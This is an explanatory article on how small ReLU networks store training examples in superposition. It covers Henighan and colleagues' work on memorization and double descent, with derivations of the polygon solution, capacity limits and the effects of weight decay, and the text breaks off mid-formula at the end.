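# Superposition, memorization and double descent: how small networks store training examples

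## Background: superposition, memorization and double descent

Memorization means that a trained model holds information about particular training examples beyond the patterns they share with others. Superposition is a way for a neural network to represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions. Double descent occurs when a model's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the model grows, as training goes on, or as the training data increase. Henighan, Carter and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic brought the three together in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (January 2023). They trained a very small network on datasets of different sizes and found that it stored individual examples in superposition when data were scarce and general properties when data were plentiful. Between those extremes, the error on new data rose and then fell.

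### Features and superposition

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer is a list of numbers, called neurons, that the network computes from the previous layer. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The state of a hidden layer with m neurons is a point in m-dimensional space. Much of the work on this subject uses networks with only two hidden neurons because a two-dimensional space can be drawn on paper.

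A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as a curved edge in a photograph or a mention of a particular person in a text. It is hard to give a stricter definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three and tentatively favoured defining features as properties that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. Artificial data avoid this difficulty because the experimenter decides what the features are. Each input is a list of n numbers, and each number is one feature.

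Elhage and colleagues treat a feature as a direction in the hidden space. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the hidden point moves in that direction. An m-dimensional space can contain at most m directions at right angles to one another, and a network can read features along such directions without disturbance from the others. Any further feature must overlap with some of these, so reading one feature picks up a little of another. This disturbance is called interference. In superposition, a network represents more than m features, with some interference between them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that also requires some decoder to be able to recover the feature values to a stated accuracy, because otherwise any set of overlapping directions would count as superposition.

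Superposition is easy to confuse with a neuron responding to several unrelated things, which can happen without it. Suppose two features are represented by directions at right angles, one along each neuron. If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions remain at right angles and no information is lost.

Interference causes little error when features are sparse. The sparsity S is the probability that a given feature is zero in a given example. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two on-or-off features share one dimension, with one stored as +1 and the other as −1. If only one feature is present, the sign identifies it. If both are present, they cancel and the decoder outputs zero for both. When each feature is present independently with probability p, the expected error is 2p², compared with p for keeping one feature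 perfectly and dropping the other. Sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.1 the error is one fifth as large.

### The ReLU output model and the pentagon

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a network with a single hidden layer, whose task is to compress an input and then rebuild it. They named it the ReLU output model:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

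Here x is the input, a list of n feature values, each zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Multiplying x by W gives the hidden vector h, which has only m numbers, and column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and multiplying h by it measures how far h extends along each feature's direction. The bias b adds one adjustable number per feature. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number with zero, and the result x′ is the network's reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared differences between x and x′, counting errors more heavily for features the experimenter marked as important. Since m is smaller than n, the network cannot simply copy its input.

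With five features of unequal importance and two hidden dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on sparsity. When every feature was always present, the trained network represented the two most important features at right angles and did not represent the other three. At S = 0.8 it represented four, as two pairs pointing opposite ways. At S = 0.9 it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. The chance that two or more of the five features occur in the same example is about 26% at S = 0.8 and about 8% at S = 0.9.

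The pentagon works because a ReLU and a negative bias can remove the interference between features. The spokes are 72 degrees apart. Suppose each has length 1 and only feature 1 is present, with value 1, so that h lies at the tip of spoke 1. The projections of h onto the five spokes are then 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. A bias of −0.31, added before the ReLU, removes the two small positive values as well, but it also shrinks the value for feature 1 from 1 to 0.69. Longer spokes would recover some of that loss. The network has picked out the right feature from five using two numbers, so each feature has, in effect, two-fifths of a dimension.

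The pentagon works well when one feature is present at a time, but it can fail badly with two. If features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength, their sum points exactly along spoke 2, which lies between them. With the same bias, the network then outputs feature 2, which is absent, and neither of the features that are present.

All this depends on the ReLU. Without it the network is linear, and a linear network does best by keeping the m most important features and dropping the rest. The particular shapes deserve less weight because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a different training objective or correlated features produce different arrangements. Elhage and colleagues also thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

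### Three senses of memorization

Researchers use the word "memorization" for at least three different measurements, and a model can score high on one and low on another.

Recitation is the reproduction of a training text word for word when the model receives its beginning. In the usual test, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the experimenter takes 100 tokens of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one), supplies the first 50, and checks whether the model continues with exactly the other 50. A model can sometimes pass without having stored the passage. For example, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* that a model can count from 1 to 1,000 without ever having seen that exact text. In *Extractable Memorization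 From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a language model with a public training corpus, on ten-token continuations from Wikipedia. It reproduced passages from outside its training data about 24% as often as passages from inside it, so roughly a quarter of the apparent recitations were no evidence of memorization. Their remedy is to run every such test on comparable unseen text as well.

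Counterfactual memorization is how much worse a model does on a document when that document is left out of training. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a document x as

mem(x) = (average performance on x of models trained with x) − (average performance on x of models trained without x)

where performance is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly. To estimate it they trained 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so that every document had many models on either side of the comparison. An announcement printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65. A stock-options notice that existed in many near-identical copies scored 0.04, because a model that missed one copy learned the wording from the others. This measure can give a very different picture from recitation. In *Detecting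 Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), a model completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions almost word for word, which looks like memorization until one learns that the reference model used for comparison managed 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions were ones that the first model could complete and the reference model could not.

The third sense, a gap between training loss and test loss, describes the whole model rather than any single text. Loss measures how wrong the model's outputs are, and training reduces it. Test loss is the same measure on examples outside the training data. A model with low training loss and high test loss has overfitted. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained on C4, a large collection of web pages, show a similar gap in accuracy. They predicted 44% of tokens correctly in their training text and 28% in unseen text.

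Ghosh and colleagues showed that the measures can disagree about which strings the same model memorizes first. They trained a language model on strings from an artificial grammar and tracked three that differed in frequency. One measure, similar to recitation, counts a string as memorized once the loss on it drops below a fixed level. By this measure, the model memorized the most frequent string first, in the sixth pass through the data, and the rarest last, in the twelfth. The counterfactual measure reversed the order. A frequent string follows the same rules as many others, so the model learns to predict it fairly well even without seeing it, and training on the string itself takes longer to make a difference.

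### Double descent

Statistics textbooks describe test error as a U-shaped curve. A model with too few parameters (adjustable numbers) misses real structure in the data, a model with too many fits random variation in its training sample, and the best size lies somewhere between. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended this curve to larger models and named the result double descent. In one experiment, they fitted 10,000 images of handwritten digits with two-layer networks whose first layer was random and fixed, varying the number of units in that layer. Test error fell and then rose to a peak at 10,000 units, one for each image. At that size, the network fitted its training images exactly but was useless for classifying new ones. With more units, the error fell again and ended below the lowest point of the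 U.

The peak occurs at the interpolation threshold, where a model can only just fit its training data exactly. The threshold depends on the task as well as the model. Belkin and colleagues trained an ordinary network on 4,000 images in ten classes and found the threshold at about 40,000 parameters (the number of examples times the number of classes), or about 50 hidden neurons.

Double descent was observed before it had that name. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it to work by Opper and others in 1989 and argues that it is not specific to neural networks, since simple linear models also show it.

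Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, showed the pattern in modern image classifiers and translation models, and along more than one axis:

- **Model size.** Test error peaks at the size where the network first manages to fit its training set, and falls for larger networks.
- **Training time.** With a large network of fixed size, test error falls early in training, rises as the training error approaches zero, and falls again if training continues.
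- **Data.** With the network fixed, adding examples can make the test loss worse. Some translation models did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000.

To cover all three, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error. Test error can rise when this number is close to the size of the training set, because the model then has barely enough freedom to fit the examples and small amounts of noise can distort the whole fit. A larger model or longer training raises the complexity past the size of the dataset. Adding data has the opposite effect, so a network that can fit every example in a small dataset passes through the point where the two are equal as the dataset grows. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) covers the same effect in one of the simplest models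 in statistics.

In a companion blog post, *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019), the same researchers gave the example of a polynomial of degree 1,000 that passes through every training point and still follows the true curve quite closely. They advised that overfitting need not hurt if one goes "all in" instead of "barely overfitting".

Double descent does not always occur. Nakkiran and colleagues saw it most clearly when they deliberately mislabelled some of the training images. With correct labels, the peak often flattened into a plateau, although it remained in several of their experiments. Stopping training early usually removed the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally do not find double descent.

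### A lookup table with shared neurons

Henighan and colleagues began by asking how a language model can reproduce text word for word. The most obvious mechanism is a lookup table, in which the network has one neuron for each memorized sequence. The neuron fires when that sequence appears and triggers the right continuation. This would work, but it would be extremely wasteful because each neuron would be inactive for every other sequence.

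Superposition might remove the waste. The pentagon failed when two features were present together, but two memorized sequences never are, because the model processes only one sequence at a time. Only the milder interference from a single active direction would remain, and a ReLU and a negative bias can filter that out. Many sequences could then share a few neurons, each with its own direction instead of its own neuron. Such a direction would be a datapoint feature, which represents a single training example, whereas a generalizing feature represents a property that many examples share, including examples the network has never seen.

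Elhage and colleagues had trained their earlier networks on an unlimited supply of fresh examples, so the networks had no fixed set to memorize and the experiments could not have revealed datapoint features. Henighan and colleagues therefore kept the ReLU output model but limited the number of training examples, to see whether the network would use its directions to represent the examples themselves.

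## How a two-dimensional network stores training examples

Henighan and colleagues used a ReLU output model with n = 10,000 input features and only m = 2 hidden dimensions. Each feature was zero with probability S = 0.999, so an average example had ten nonzero features. They trained separate networks on sets of T examples, with T ranging from a handful to many thousands. When T was small, the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example.

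### The data and the training

Using two hidden dimensions made it possible to plot the results. The extreme sparsity was meant to make the examples orthogonal, or at right angles to one another. Two examples are orthogonal if multiplying their values feature by feature and adding the products gives zero. No value in these data is negative, so nothing can cancel a positive product, and the sum is zero only if the two examples have no active features in common. With ten active features out of 10,000, most pairs happen to share none.

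The large n lets each example combine several features and still rarely overlap with another. Giving each example a single active feature would be an easier way to make them orthogonal, but then storing an example would be the same as storing a feature, and the experiment could not distinguish between them.

Henighan and colleagues also rescaled every example to length 1, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared values. Without rescaling, lengths would typically vary by about a fifth, because some examples have more active features, or stronger ones, than others. The researchers would have preferred to get nearly equal lengths by using more active features per example, since random variation averages out over more features, but this would have required very large inputs. Reducing the variation to about 2% without causing more overlaps would take about 1,000 active features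 out of 100 million.

The researchers trained the networks for 50,000 updates with AdamW, a standard method that adapts the step size for each weight to that weight's recent history. Every update used the whole training set instead of the usual small random batch. With features this rare, a batch gives a very noisy estimate of which way to move the weights, and good solutions are already hard to find in two dimensions. The learning rate, which scales the steps, rose to 0.001 over the first 2,500 updates and then fell gradually to zero. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, was 0.01. This is fairly mild, and double descent is strongest when weight decay is low. In some experiments, they trained several networks from different random starting weights and kept the one with the lowest training loss.

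The loss was again the squared reconstruction error, this time with every feature weighted equally. Since each example has length 1, a network that outputs only zeros has a loss of 1.

### Order in the hidden vectors, disorder in the weights

Elhage and colleagues had earlier plotted the columns of W, one arrow per feature, and found pentagons and other regular shapes. The same plot for a network trained on a small dataset shows an irregular scatter. Henighan and colleagues then plotted the hidden vectors of the training examples, h = Wx, and found T points evenly spaced around a circle.

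Part of the disorder comes from features that are zero in every training example. With 30 examples, this is true of about 9,700 of the 10,000 features. Training only has to keep the outputs for these features at zero, which leaves their columns largely unconstrained. Hobbhahn (2023), in *More findings on memorization and double descent*, saw the effect in a related network with an additional ReLU between its layers. The columns for unused inputs kept their random starting values and formed a rectangle around the origin. With starting values drawn from a normal distribution instead of a uniform one, they formed a circle.

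The other 300 or so columns matter, but there are about ten for each example and their lengths differ. The polygon appears only when the network adds them up, weighted by how much of each a training example contains.

### The memorizing solution by hand

The polygon is not hard to build without any training. Take T examples of length 1 that have no active features in common.

1. **Place the examples.** Choose a circle of radius r and put the hidden vectors h₁, …, h_T on it at equal angles, so that neighbours are 2π/T apart (360 degrees divided by T).

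2. **Build W.** Each active feature belongs to exactly one example. If feature i has the value xᵢ in example k, make column i of W equal to xᵢhₖ. Set the columns of all unused features to zero. When example k enters the network, each of its active features contributes xᵢ × xᵢhₖ. The squares of the xᵢ add up to 1, so the hidden vector is hₖ, as intended.

3. **Read the hidden vector.** The network multiplies the hidden vector by Wᵀ. For example k, this gives feature i the value xᵢr². Other examples also produce a signal for feature i, although they do not contain it. An example at an angle φ from example k gives xᵢr² cos φ. The largest of these unwanted signals comes from the two nearest neighbours and equals xᵢr² cos(2π/T).

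4. **Set the bias.** Make bᵢ equal to −xᵢr² cos(2π/T). This cuts the signal from the nearest neighbours to exactly zero. Examples further round the circle now give negative values, which the ReLU replaces with zero. For example k, the output is xᵢr²(1 − cos(2π/T)).

5. **Choose the radius.** The output should equal xᵢ, and it does when

r² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/T))

The network then reproduces every training example exactly. For five examples, r is about 1.2. The pentagon described earlier had spokes of length 1 and returned only 0.69 of the signal, while these longer spokes return all of it. The table gives the radius for larger training sets and two other quantities that follow from it.

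| Training examples (T) | Radius (r) | Bias needed, as a multiple of the feature's value | Distance from a corner to the line through its two neighbours (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.45 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.3 | −4.2 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 6.8 | −45 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | 225 | −50,660 | 0.0044 |

Exact recall is possible here because a stored example always has the same strength in the input, whereas the strength of a general feature can vary. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, analysed the same network with two hidden dimensions and one active feature at a time, whose value could be anything from 0 to 1. They proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. The loss itself is still above zero at these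 points. For six features in a hexagon, it is 0.048, compared with 0.333 for a network that outputs only zeros.

The fixed bias is the reason. Suppose the hexagon has r² = 2 and a bias of −1, which is the exact solution for inputs of strength 1. An input of 1 gives 2 − 1 = 1, but an input of 0.5 gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the network loses it. Training on varying inputs can only produce a compromise, whereas a network trained repeatedly on the same few examples can tune each bias to a single value.

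### How many examples fit

Henighan and colleagues note that the model could memorize any number of orthogonal examples of length 1 if it computed with infinite precision. This is because each output of the network is positive on one side of a straight line through the hidden space and zero on the other, and such a line can separate any corner of a regular polygon from all the others, no matter how many corners there are.

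With the radius given above, neighbouring corners of the polygon stay √2 (about 1.41) apart as T grows, the same distance as between two orthogonal examples of length 1 in the original 10,000-dimensional space. The circle grows in proportion to the number of examples. The difficulty is that a larger circle is flatter, so each corner sticks out less from the line through its neighbours. At T = 1,000, the circle is 450 across and each corner sticks out by less than 0.005.

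This makes numerical precision a constraint. At T = 1,000, the network has to subtract two nearly equal numbers, each about 50,000 times larger than their difference. The common 32-bit number format keeps about seven significant digits, so the difference would be accurate to only two or three. At around T = 20,000, the rounding error would be as large as the difference itself.

Shi and colleagues give a more general limit. If each of m coordinates lies between −R and R, and values must differ by at least δ to be distinguishable, then the hidden space can hold at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m distinct messages. For the radius and spacing of the 30-cornered polygon, the limit is about 110. The polygon uses far fewer because no straight line can separate a point in its interior from all the others. Using the interior would require a more powerful decoder than a single layer of ReLUs.

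In these experiments, the training procedure was probably a tighter limit than precision. An AdamW update moves a weight or bias by at most roughly the learning rate, and the learning rates over all 50,000 updates add up to about 25. A typical active feature has a value of about 0.27 after rescaling, so by the table it needs a bias of about −12 when T = 30. At T = 50 it needs about −34, which is more than the updates can add up to. Henighan and colleagues found that the hidden vectors were longest at around T = 30 and became shorter in larger datasets. They did not test whether the length of training was responsible, but these estimates are consistent with that explanation.

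Weight decay limits how much longer training would help. At each update, it shrinks a weight by 1% of its size, multiplied by the learning rate. Once a weight reaches about 100, this shrinkage cancels the largest gradient-based step that AdamW normally takes. A typical feature would need a bias of that size at about T = 85.

Hobbhahn's experiments support the same conclusion. When each input had a single active feature of fixed strength and all features were equally important, the network could store "a practically unbounded number of concepts". Hobbhahn attributed the remaining errors to weight decay and other training settings.

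A network that cannot reach the full radius can still store training examples at reduced strength. If r² and the biases are half the size needed for full strength, the network reproduces every training example at half strength, with no interference from the others. The loss is then 0.25, much lower than the loss of 1 for a network that stores nothing.

### Dimensionality

With 30 examples in two dimensions, each has much less than a dimension to itself. Henighan and colleagues measured the share by adapting a formula that Elhage and colleagues had used for features. The dimensionality of training example i is

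Dᵢ = |hᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

where ĥᵢ is the vector of length 1 that points in the same direction as hᵢ, and the sum runs over all training examples, including i itself. The top of the fraction is the squared length of the example's hidden vector. The bottom measures how much all the hidden vectors together extend along that direction. If no other example extends along it at all, the two are equal and D is 1. The more the others overlap with it, the closer D comes to zero.

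For a regular polygon with three or more corners, the top is r². Each term at the bottom is r² times the squared cosine of an angle, and the squared cosines of T evenly spaced angles add up to T/2. Therefore

D = r² / (r² × T/2) = 2/T

Five examples get two-fifths of a dimension each, and 30 get one-fifteenth each. The shares always add up to 2, the number of hidden dimensions. Shi and colleagues give the general rule that the total can never exceed m, the number of hidden dimensions in a network of any size. In the networks trained on small datasets, the examples had dimensionalities close to 2/T, where T is the number of training examples, while the individual features had small dimensionalities.

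The radius cancels out of the formula, so dimensionality doesn't measure how accurately the network reproduces an example. A 30-cornered polygon with a radius of 1 would also have a dimensionality of 2/30, but its outputs would be only about 2% of full strength if the biases removed all interference. The evidence that the points form regular polygons comes from the plots, not from values near 2/T, because a large number of points at random angles around a circle would have nearly the same dimensionality.

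### When two examples share a feature

So far the examples have had no active features in common, which is true of most pairs in the actual data but not all. The chance that a particular feature is active in both of two examples is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. With 10,000 features, about 1% of pairs share at least one active feature. Each example overlaps with about one other when T = 100, and with about ten others when T = 1,000.

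A single shared feature can make exact recall impossible. Suppose feature i is active only in examples A and B. Its output must be positive for both and zero for all other examples, so a straight line must separate A and B from every other corner. Such a line exists if A and B are neighbours on the circle. Otherwise, any line that cuts off both also cuts off all the corners between them on one side, and the network wrongly outputs feature i for those examples too.

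The network could avoid this by placing overlapping examples next to each other, but each corner has only two neighbours, so an example that shares different features with three others cannot be next to all of them. At T = 100, about eight examples are likely to have three or more overlaps. At T = 1,000, nearly all do.

These errors also become more serious as T grows. If the network leaves out the features that examples share, an example loses about one of its ten active features at T = 100, and the network can still reconstruct the rest correctly. At T = 1,000, about six of the ten also occur in another training example, so the example would lose most of its features.

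More hidden dimensions would relax the constraint. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, studied a similar geometric problem in the last layer of a language model. They proved that a hidden vector with 2k dimensions is enough for the model to spread its probability evenly over any chosen set of k tokens, provided the earlier layers can produce whatever hidden vectors the task requires. With training examples in place of tokens, two dimensions are enough to pick out any one example and four are enough to pick out any two. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, finds that 2k dimensions can also be enough for systems that match captions to images of scenes with k objects. The two-dimensional network is an unusually severe case because it can pick out single examples but not arbitrary pairs.

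In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, two of the original researchers and Adam Jermyn, who had replicated their results, later put the limit for exact memorization at about 1,000 examples. They wrote that below this size the examples are "mutually orthogonal with high probability". That is true of any given pair, but the limit is much too high for a whole dataset. The chance that no two examples overlap falls to about one half at T = 12 and about 1% at T = 30. Exact recall may remain possible somewhat beyond that, because occasional overlaps do little harm as long as the overlapping examples can be neighbours, but it is almost certainly impossible by T = 100. The limit of 1,000 is better read as the size at which overlaps become too common for the network to treat most examples as separate.

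### Choices that bring the polygon out

Henighan and colleagues said they chose the task "to produce the most extreme version of the phenomenon we wish to highlight". The clearest polygons appeared when high sparsity made the examples orthogonal and rescaling gave them similar lengths.

Equal length matters because the network has tied weights, meaning it uses the same table W to write an example into the hidden space and to read it back. In the solution worked out above, the required radius is proportional to the example's length, so an example that is 20% longer has to be about 20% further from the centre. A regular polygon allows only very small differences in radius. With 30 evenly spaced corners, a point that falls just over 2% short of the circle is behind the line through its neighbours, and no straight line can separate it from the other points. Without rescaling, the lengths would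 vary by about ten times as much.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Paper: Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* explained the same requirement in terms of coordinates. The memorizing solution switches from describing an input by its features to describing it by the training examples, and then switches back. Because the weights are tied, the second switch (Wᵀ) must be the transpose of the first (W). The transpose undoes the first switch only if that switch is a rotation, which requires the training examples to be orthogonal and have length 1.

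With untied weights, meaning separate tables for writing and reading, the hidden vectors would not need equal lengths. Henighan and colleagues thought untied weights would probably be closer to most real networks. The vectors would then generally differ in length and would not form perfect polygons, so the regular shape is partly a product of the setup. The network can store examples without this shape, because the readout only requires that a line can separate each example from the others.

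In the same discussion, one of the researchers said the task "wasn't specifically tuned for overfitting / memorization". This fairly describes the basic task, which came from the earlier work on features. It is harder to reconcile with the paper, which says that the rescaling was meant to make memorization easier and that producing the behaviour "required careful tuning of hyperparameters" (settings such as the learning rate). However, Chris Olah, one of the researchers, had predicted the result in roughly this setup before Henighan ran the experiments. His successful prediction is good evidence that the reasoning about superposition was right, but because of the tuning, the experiment cannot show how often ordinary training would lead to the same solution.

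Olah and Henighan reported that even with these settings, some training runs on small datasets failed to produce a polygon because the points did not form a single circle. They believed the network had placed the points on two circles of different radii and then failed to merge them. A line can separate an inner point from the others only if the nearest outer points are far enough away, so these arrangements have wide gaps between neighboring inner and outer points. If the inner circle is 80% as large as the outer one, a single inner point between two outer points needs a gap of at least 37 degrees on each side, compared with 12 degrees between the corners of a regular 30-sided polygon. This wastes space, but the points cannot easily move closer together without some of them becoming unreadable along the way. The researchers found training much less sensitive to the starting weights in networks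 with more than three hidden dimensions.

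## What changes as the dataset and the network grow

Henighan and colleagues repeated the experiment over a wide range of training set sizes, still with two hidden dimensions, and measured the dimensionality of every feature and every training example. Up to about T = 700, the training examples had equal shares of the hidden space. From about T = 5,000, five of the 10,000 features took up most of it. Test loss peaked between those sizes, at only about 1% above the loss of a network that outputs all zeros.

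The two boundaries are rough estimates from Adam Jermyn, who compared the published results with a replication. Anthropic's July 2023 update puts them at about 1,000 and 10,000 instead.

### From examples to features

As the training set grows, features start to recur and examples start to overlap. The table gives the averages that follow from S = 0.999 and n = 10,000.

| Training examples (T) | Occurrences of each feature | Features that occur at least once | Other examples that share a feature with a given example |
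|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.03 | 3% | 0.3 |
| 700 | 0.7 | 50% | 7 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99% | 50 |

In the small datasets, the examples had dimensionalities close to m/T, as in the polygons, and no feature had a large share of a dimension to itself. This pattern lasted until about T = 700, well beyond the point where exact recall becomes impossible. It can continue after exact recall fails because dimensionality does not measure accuracy.

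Between about 700 and 5,000 examples, the plots became irregular. Neither the features nor the examples formed a recognizable shape, and Henighan and colleagues could not say what the network was doing. They later traced much of the disorder to training runs that had failed to find the best solution.

When the network was trained on the large datasets, the columns of W for five features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995 features. All features were equally common and had equal weight in the loss, so the task did not favour these five.

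The hidden vectors of the training examples also formed a pentagon, although for a different reason than in the small datasets. An example that contains only one of the five features lands on that feature's spoke. About 99.5% of examples contain none of the five, so their hidden vectors stay close to the centre. Only about one in 100,000 contains two or more, and these lie between the spokes. At T = 5,000, the network can therefore recover anything substantial for only about 25 training examples, and for each of them it typically recovers one of ten active features. The solution generalizes because it works equally well on new examples, but it recovers very little of the information in them.

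The five features had dimensionalities noticeably below the two-fifths expected for a pentagon. Henighan and colleagues attributed the shortfall to the other 9,995 features, and a rough calculation shows that this is plausible. The dimensionality of a feature follows the same formula as that of an example, with the columns of W in place of the hidden vectors. If the five main columns have length 1, together they add 2.5 to the denominator, which gives a dimensionality of 1/2.5 = 0.4. If the other columns each have a length of 0.01 and a random direction, each adds only about 0.00005, but all 9,995 together add about 0.5, and the dimensionality falls to 1/3, or 0.33. With a length of 0.02, it would fall to 0.22.

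### How large the bump is

The solution a network reaches depends partly on which examples are in its training set. A set with few overlaps between examples is easier to memorize. Henighan and colleagues therefore drew four random datasets of each size, trained a network on each, and averaged the test losses. The average loss had a clear bump between the memorizing and generalizing solutions. Four datasets per size is a small sample, but the bump also appeared in networks of other widths.

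Jermyn reports a peak loss of about 1.01. A network that outputs only zeros has a loss of exactly 1, so at the peak the trained network did slightly worse on new examples than if it had output nothing. This can happen if it outputs features that are absent. For example, if the network output a complete but unrelated training example for one unseen example in a hundred, and zeros for the rest, its average loss would be 1.01.

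Past the peak, the loss could not fall far below 1, the zero-output baseline. Each feature accounts for one ten-thousandth of the loss on average, so a network that reconstructed five features perfectly would reduce the loss by 0.05%, to 0.9995. The bump is about 20 times as large as that reduction. A 1% reduction would require reconstructing 100 features perfectly.

In the LessWrong discussion *Paper: Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, one of the researchers wrote that the feature solution was "the only version that does better than random" on test loss. The margin is so small that the loss is weak evidence of what the network has learned. A network that ignored its input and always output each feature's average value would reduce the loss by about 0.07%, slightly more than a perfect pentagon would. The pentagon itself is better evidence that the network represents features.

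The test loss also has little room for a first descent. A network that has memorized 30 examples by the method worked out earlier gives almost no output for unseen ones. About three-quarters of unseen examples contain none of the features in its training set. For most of the rest, a single shared feature moves the hidden vector less than a tenth of the way to a corner of the polygon, and the biases suppress any output until the vector is about 98% of the way there. The test loss should therefore start very close to 1, rise to about 1.01 and end slightly below 1. This matches the rise and second fall of a double descent curve, but the first fall is missing or too small to matter.

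### The size of the weights

Henighan and colleagues also tracked how large the weights became. The norm of W or b is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norms and the lengths of the hidden vectors rose with T in the smallest datasets. They peaked at around T = 30, fell steeply in the middle of the range, and levelled off in the largest datasets.

The early rise fits the polygon solution. In the hand-built version, the norm of W is r√T and the norm of b is r²cos(2π/T)√T. Both grow with T, but the norm of b grows faster. It should start smaller than the norm of W and overtake it at T = 7. Jermyn describes the same order in the trained networks, where the bias norm was smaller at first, then larger, and smaller again once the network represented features.

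Jermyn also describes the norm of W in the original plot as roughly level between T = 100 and T = 1,000. This is compatible with a peak at 30, because W has to store more examples as T grows and can store each one more weakly without changing its overall size. When the examples do not overlap, the squared norm of W is the sum of the squared lengths of all the hidden vectors. If that sum stays the same while the number of examples rises tenfold, each hidden vector must shrink to about a third of its length.

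An experiment in the 2026 blog post *How does memorization affect l2?* produced a similar curve in a different kind of network. The network learned to assign random inputs to 17 classes, with labels chosen at random, so there was no general rule to learn. It had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and trained for 1,000 updates on datasets of 50 to 25,600 examples. Its weight norm grew more during training as the dataset size increased up to 3,200 examples, then grew less with larger datasets.

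One hypothesis in the post is that the peak marks the network's capacity. A random choice among 17 classes takes about 4.1 bits to store, so if each of the roughly 10,000 parameters can hold 2 bits, the limit is about 5,000 examples. With fewer examples, the weights do not have to move far, while a larger number pulls them in conflicting directions. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed 2 bits. Liu, in *Memory 2*, cites 3.6 bits per parameter for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, which would raise the limit to almost 9,000. The number of updates was also the same for every dataset, so the larger ones may simply have needed more training.

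Even so, the experiment is a useful comparison because the weight norm fell even though there was nothing to generalize. A falling norm is therefore not a reliable sign that a network has switched to general features. The ReLU output model supports this, since its hidden vectors began to shrink at around T = 30, well below the dataset size at which the pentagon appeared.

Some theorists think weight norms describe a model's complexity better than its number of parameters does. *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (2025) develops this approach for regression on random features and notes that test error can behave very differently in models of the same size. The two-dimensional network shows how parameter counts can mislead, because it reached very different solutions with the same 30,000 parameters. However, the norm does not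 explain the bump in any simple way either, since the norms peaked at around T = 30, far below the dataset sizes at which the test loss was highest.

### Wider networks

A result in two dimensions could easily be specific to such a small space, or be caused by the difficulty of training a network there. To check, Henighan and colleagues varied both the number of hidden dimensions m and T. They trained four networks for each combination, kept all other settings the same, and plotted the average test loss as a grid.

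At some widths, adding training examples still raised the test loss before lowering it, as in the two-dimensional case. In parts of the grid, a wider network also did worse than a narrower one trained on the same number of examples. So the effect also occurs beyond m = 2, and whether a dataset is in the bad range depends on both the number of examples and the size of the network. Work on double descent in image classifiers also found that the peak moved with both.

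In *More findings on memorization and double descent*, Hobbhahn produced a similar grid for a network with separate weights for its two layers and a ReLU between them. The transition again ran across several hidden sizes. Hobbhahn also measured accuracy, counting an output as correct if its largest value was for the same feature as the input's largest value. Beyond the transition, accuracy on unseen examples was better than chance. This result is easier to interpret than a loss slightly below 1, because always giving the same output would not raise accuracy above chance.

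### Weight decay and training time

Henighan and colleagues tested the effects of weight decay and training length on networks with m = 4, because these were much less prone to failed runs than those with m = 2. The bump grew when weight decay was below the usual 0.01, shrank when it was above, and was gone at 1.0. With weight decay back at 0.01, longer training produced a larger bump.

Both results make sense if the bump depends on large weights. As explained earlier, weight decay of 0.01 stops an AdamW weight from growing much beyond 100. By the same reasoning, a value of 1.0 stops it at about 1. In the two-dimensional polygon, a typical feature needs a bias of about 1 with only ten training examples. Four dimensions leave more room, so the numbers would differ, but such strong weight decay should still make it hard to store many examples at full strength. Longer training has the opposite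 effect because it lets the weights move further from their starting values. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that the right penalty on large weights removes the bump in linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The proof assumes that the inputs vary equally in every direction and that the labels contain some random noise. Under these assumptions, an additional training example never increases the expected test error if the best penalty is used.

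The reason is visible in their formula for the error. Each direction in the input space contributes an amount

σ² / (γ² + λ)

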